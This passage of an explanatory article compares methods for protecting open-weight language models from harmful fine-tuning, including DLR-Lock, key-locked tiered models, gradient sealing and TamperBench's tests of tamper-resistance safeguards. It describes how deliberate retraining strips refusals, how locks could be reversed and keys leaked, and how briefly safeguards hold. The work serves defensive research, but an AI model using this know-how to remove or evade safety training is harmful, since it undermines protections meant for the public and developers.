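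C(g → p) ≥ κ × C(f → p)

The locked model's loss on every task must also stay within a small tolerance of the original's. If κ is 10, a job that takes 20 GPU-hours on the original takes at least 200 on the locked model. Time spent searching for good training settings counts towards the total. The definition excludes people with the resources to train or distil a comparable model from scratch, since no lock could stop them.

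This is a standard to aim for, because nobody can test every task and training method. It covers harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, so a lock that meets it must also make the hospital's training more expensive.

### How DLR-Lock works

DLR-Lock, the method that Sakamoto and colleagues developed at Apple, exploits the fact that training a model requires keeping more numbers in memory than running it does. When the four-layer example from earlier runs, each layer needs only the number that the layer below has just produced. Training has to keep all four layer inputs (1, 2, 2 and 6), because each weight's gradient depends on its layer's input. The more layers a model has, the more inputs the training program has to keep.

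DLR-Lock replaces the feed-forward part of every layer with a long chain of small steps. Each step computes

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢUᵢσ(Vᵢ norm(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the list of d numbers that represents a token, and norm rescales it to a standard size. The matrix Vᵢ reduces the list to r numbers, σ applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and Uᵢ expands the result back to d numbers. The constant αᵢ sets how much the step contributes.

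In the locked version of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, d is 1,024, r is 32 and each chain has 141 steps. The matrices in each chain contain 141 × 2 × 1,024 × 32 weights, or about 9.2 million, slightly fewer than in the part they replace. Running the chain therefore takes about as much arithmetic as running the original part.

Full fine-tuning has to keep about 3d + 2r numbers per token in memory at every step, or about 12 million per token over the model's 28 layers. At two bytes per number, a batch of 8,192 tokens would need roughly 200 gigabytes, but the GPUs in the experiments had 80.

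LoRA helps less than usual because the backward pass still has to go through every chain, even if users freeze the chains and train only small matrices in the attention parts. Storing the intermediate values for that pass takes about 70 gigabytes for the same batch, and with everything else in memory, the job no longer fits on one GPU. Users can discard these values and recompute them when needed, but this adds about a third to the arithmetic.

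Sakamoto and colleagues first train each chain separately to reproduce the output of the part it replaces. They then train all the chains together until the locked model's predictions are close to the original's. They leave the attention parts unchanged.

### What locking costs people who only run the model

Locking reduced accuracy on most tests, and the largest model lost the most knowledge. These are the scores before and after locking, in percent:

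| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.3 → 36.8 | 33.7 → 29.0 | 47.3 → 43.5 | 63.8 → 63.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4 → 48.5 | 43.0 → 38.9 | 60.4 → 56.2 | 77.6 → 78.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 → 58.1 | 56.7 → 49.7 | 74.9 → 70.1 | 86.6 → 83.5 |

On MMLU, the locked 8-billion-parameter model scored only 2.7 points more than the unlocked 1.7-billion-parameter model. Someone whose work depends on the kind of knowledge MMLU tests might prefer the smaller model, which is cheaper to run and much easier to fine-tune.

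Sakamoto and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. They didn't have the data that Alibaba used to train Qwen3, and they trained the chains on the same 820 million tokens whatever the model's size. To avoid the first problem, they trained their own models from scratch and locked them using the same collection of text. Locking then lowered no accuracy score by more than 2.9 points. But these models did no better than guessing on MMLU even before locking, so they had little of that knowledge to lose. The result doesn't show that Alibaba could lock Qwen3-8B without a 15-point drop.

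Training the chains longer may help. With three times as much joint training, the locked Qwen3-0.6B predicted Wikipedia text as well as the original did. Sakamoto and colleagues don't report whether its MMLU score also recovered.

The locked model is also slower, because the steps in a chain have to run one after another and each is too small to use a GPU fully. With software written for the chains, the locked Qwen3-8B took 2.35 times as long as the original to process texts of 1,024 tokens. For texts of 32,768 tokens, where attention takes up more of the time, it took 1.22 times as long. Using 35 steps per chain instead of 143 reduced these figures to 1.24 and 1.04.

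### What locking costs people who fine-tune

Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the locked and unlocked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text. The locked model's best perplexity was about 12.2. The unlocked model matched that with about a fifth of the tokens and went on to reach 10.4. The locked model did worse when trained with LoRA in its attention parts, with a best perplexity of about 14.0.

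Training the locked model to a perplexity of 12.2 took 4.8 times as many tokens, and recomputing the discarded numbers added a third to the computation per token. Total computation was therefore at least 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4 times as much. In practice, training took 109 times as long, but ordinary software runs the chains very inefficiently, and a determined user could improve it. So for this model, text and target, locking multiplies the work of training by somewhere between 6.4 and 109. For Qwen3-1.7B, the range was 13.3 to 189.

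In one of Sakamoto and colleagues' own models, the locked version fell short of the original's quality by about as much with a chain of one step as with 142, so the chain's length doesn't explain the gap. They attribute the gap to the mismatch between the new parts and the original parts. Longer chains mainly add time and memory.

Sakamoto and colleagues are open about the fact that users with inoffensive purposes pay the higher cost too. In their view, the advantage is that no harmful dataset avoids it. The next table shows how many times as long the locked versions of their own models took to train. It compares the time each version needed to reach its best result or, for sentiment, 90 percent accuracy:

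| Training data | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 46.9 | 27.2 | 16.5 |
| Harmful answers | 39.4 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Maths | 29.0 | 30.0 | 27.4 |
| Code | 38.0 | 20.2 | 23.8 |
| Judging sentiment | 29.1 | 20.8 | 14.7 |

In the largest model, locking slowed harmful training by about as much as it slowed training on ordinary instructions, and by less than it slowed training on maths or code. These figures again reflect inefficient software. The sentiment task needed about the same number of training steps with or without the lock, so the extra time came from slower steps. Sakamoto and colleagues measured harmful training only by how well the model predicted unseen examples of harmful answers. They didn't check whether the model's own answers became more harmful.

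A lock that multiplies the cost of all fine-tuning by the same factor may deter large legitimate projects more than small harmful ones. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a lock multiplied costs by ten, a $20 job would cost $200, which would deter few people with bad intentions. The same lock would raise the cost of the final training run for Thomson Reuters' legal model from $450,000 to about $4.5 million.

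One well-funded group could also convert a locked model back into an ordinary one and share it. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that converting Qwen3-0.6B back would take at least 50 times as much computation as a single fine-tuning run, slightly more than they used to lock it. That is a lot of computation for one fine-tuning job, but little per user if a thousand people share the result.

A developer could release the locked version for free, keep the unlocked original private, and sell fine-tuning on it. This might make commercial sense, but the hospital would again have to upload its letters to the developer to fine-tune on them.

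### A key that unlocks extra abilities

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach. Anyone can run and fine-tune the published weights of its Tiered Language Models, but some of the models' abilities are hidden. Authorised users also get a secret key, which lists attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) and single feed-forward neurons to swap between layers. The swaps move about 5 percent of the weights and make the hidden abilities available.

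Rearranging an ordinary model like this would ruin it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the beginning:

1. Both arrangements learn from the same public text. The movable 5 percent of the weights learn only from the errors of the keyed arrangement, which forces the public one to manage without relying on them.
2. The developer freezes the other 95 percent and trains the movable weights on private data, with the key applied. A penalty discourages changes to the public model's predictions.

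El Feghali and colleagues built two models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters, and trained the larger one on 4 billion tokens of Spanish in the second stage. It became steadily better at predicting Spanish text with the key but didn't improve without it. Its English stayed about the same either way.

In a separate test, the larger model learned to follow instructions, and another model judged its answers. The keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50 percent to over 85 percent, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15 percent. The final win rates add up to roughly 100 percent, so the judge was probably comparing the two arrangements with each other. If so, the public arrangement's lower win rate may only mean that the keyed one improved.

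The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly with the key and could recall none of them without it. It also worked with three keys, which added German, then Turkish, then Spanish.

#### What it costs

Training both arrangements at every step would roughly double the computation needed for the first stage. El Feghali and colleagues found that they could train the keyed arrangement at only one step in 20, which adds about 5 percent, and lose little. The public model also needed about 6 percent more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. If the two increases combine, training takes about 11 percent more computation (1.05 × 1.06 = 1.11). That is much less than training two separate models would take, but a developer has to choose this method before training starts.

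#### What users can still fine-tune

Without the key, users can still fine-tune every weight. El Feghali and colleagues trained the public arrangement of the smaller model on half of the biographies. It learned them perfectly within a few passes, about as fast as an ordinary model. It learned none of the other half, even after 100 passes, although the same weights held those biographies in their keyed arrangement.

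So the key protects what the developer has taught the model but doesn't limit what users can teach it. Someone with enough Spanish text could presumably train the public model to write Spanish, and someone with harmful data could train it to do harm. The method makes most sense when the private data is hard to get, as with Thomson Reuters' legal documents. A law firm that bought the key could run the full model on its own computers. The firm could presumably fine-tune it too, though El Feghali and colleagues didn't test this.

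El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the key for a 100-billion-parameter model would be about 266 kilobytes, compared with 1.9 gigabytes for a LoRA adapter of the size that matched the key's effect in their small model. A small key is easy to deliver but also easy to leak, and the developer can't make a leaked key stop working on weights that people have already downloaded. The developer could keep the key in secure hardware, but the rearranged weights would have to stay there too, because comparing them with the public weights would reveal the swaps.

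El Feghali and colleagues don't claim to have proved the method secure, and they warn that larger models may leak private abilities in ways their small ones did not. Models this small don't have sensitive abilities, so the researchers used languages and biographies as stand-ins.

### Safeguards meant to block only harmful retraining

Ideally, a safeguard would block harmful retraining without affecting the hospital's training. Li, Wang and colleagues try to do this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) by weakening the gradients for one forbidden subject. In many models, each unit of the feed-forward part applies a curve that is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the slope of that curve, so where the slope is 0.001, a gradient of 2 shrinks to 0.002.

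The method first trains a disposable copy of the model on samples of the forbidden subject to find the units that respond most. It then adjusts the original so that such text pushes those units into the flat part of their activation curve, where they learn very little. Other text should still produce normal gradients.

This method's definition of success limits how much ordinary performance the model may lose before release, but it doesn't require the model to learn harmless tasks as easily as before. For example, a developer might block training on dangerous virology and find that the same units matter for letters about infectious diseases. The safeguard could then meet the definition and still make it harder for a hospital to fine-tune the model to write those letters.

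#### The cost before anyone retrains the model

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without several safeguards on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each question has up to ten answer choices, so guessing gets about 10 percent right.

Some safeguards greatly lowered a model's test scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 45 percent without a safeguard and 18 percent with TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering. Part of the drop occurred because the model often wrote out an answer instead of giving its letter. When Hossain and colleagues used a grader that accepted either, the score was still only 24 percent. The paper that introduced TAR had reported a fall from 67.3 to 54.7 percent on the original MMLU, close to the drop DLR-Lock caused in Qwen3-8B.

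Two other safeguards, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the scores of Llama 3 models from between 38 and 46 percent to between 7 and 9 percent, no better than guessing. The safeguards may not deserve all the blame. Ordinary training on CTRL's data, without its method of selecting examples, did similar damage, so the data or the training settings may be at fault. The T-Vaccine paper measures usefulness after harmless fine-tuning, and the model may not have been intended to work well before it.

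Not all safeguards do this much damage. One called CRL left the score at about 45 percent. Better settings reduced the loss from another, Booster, from 14 points to 8 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But none of the safeguards in TamperBench reliably withstood deliberate retraining while keeping the model useful, and Casper and colleagues report that the most durable safeguards in independent tests lasted only several hundred training steps.

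#### The effect on harmless fine-tuning

Safeguards can help honest users, because harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues scored answers to dangerous requests from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (detailed and convincing help). After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 without CRL and 0.26 with it. With or without a safeguard, the hospital should retest its model's refusals after training.

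Hossain and colleagues didn't measure how much safeguarded models gain from training on a legitimate task. A provider would need that figure to calculate gain retained, as for SOLID. It could fine-tune the same model on medical or legal data with and without the safeguard and compare the gains.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the original training data. Casper and colleagues report that this lasts better than safeguards added later when the developer removes a whole field of science, but not when the goal is a behavior such as refusing harmful requests. One filter they describe used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model might find that it lacks information about infectious diseases, and would have to fill the gaps from its own records or published papers.
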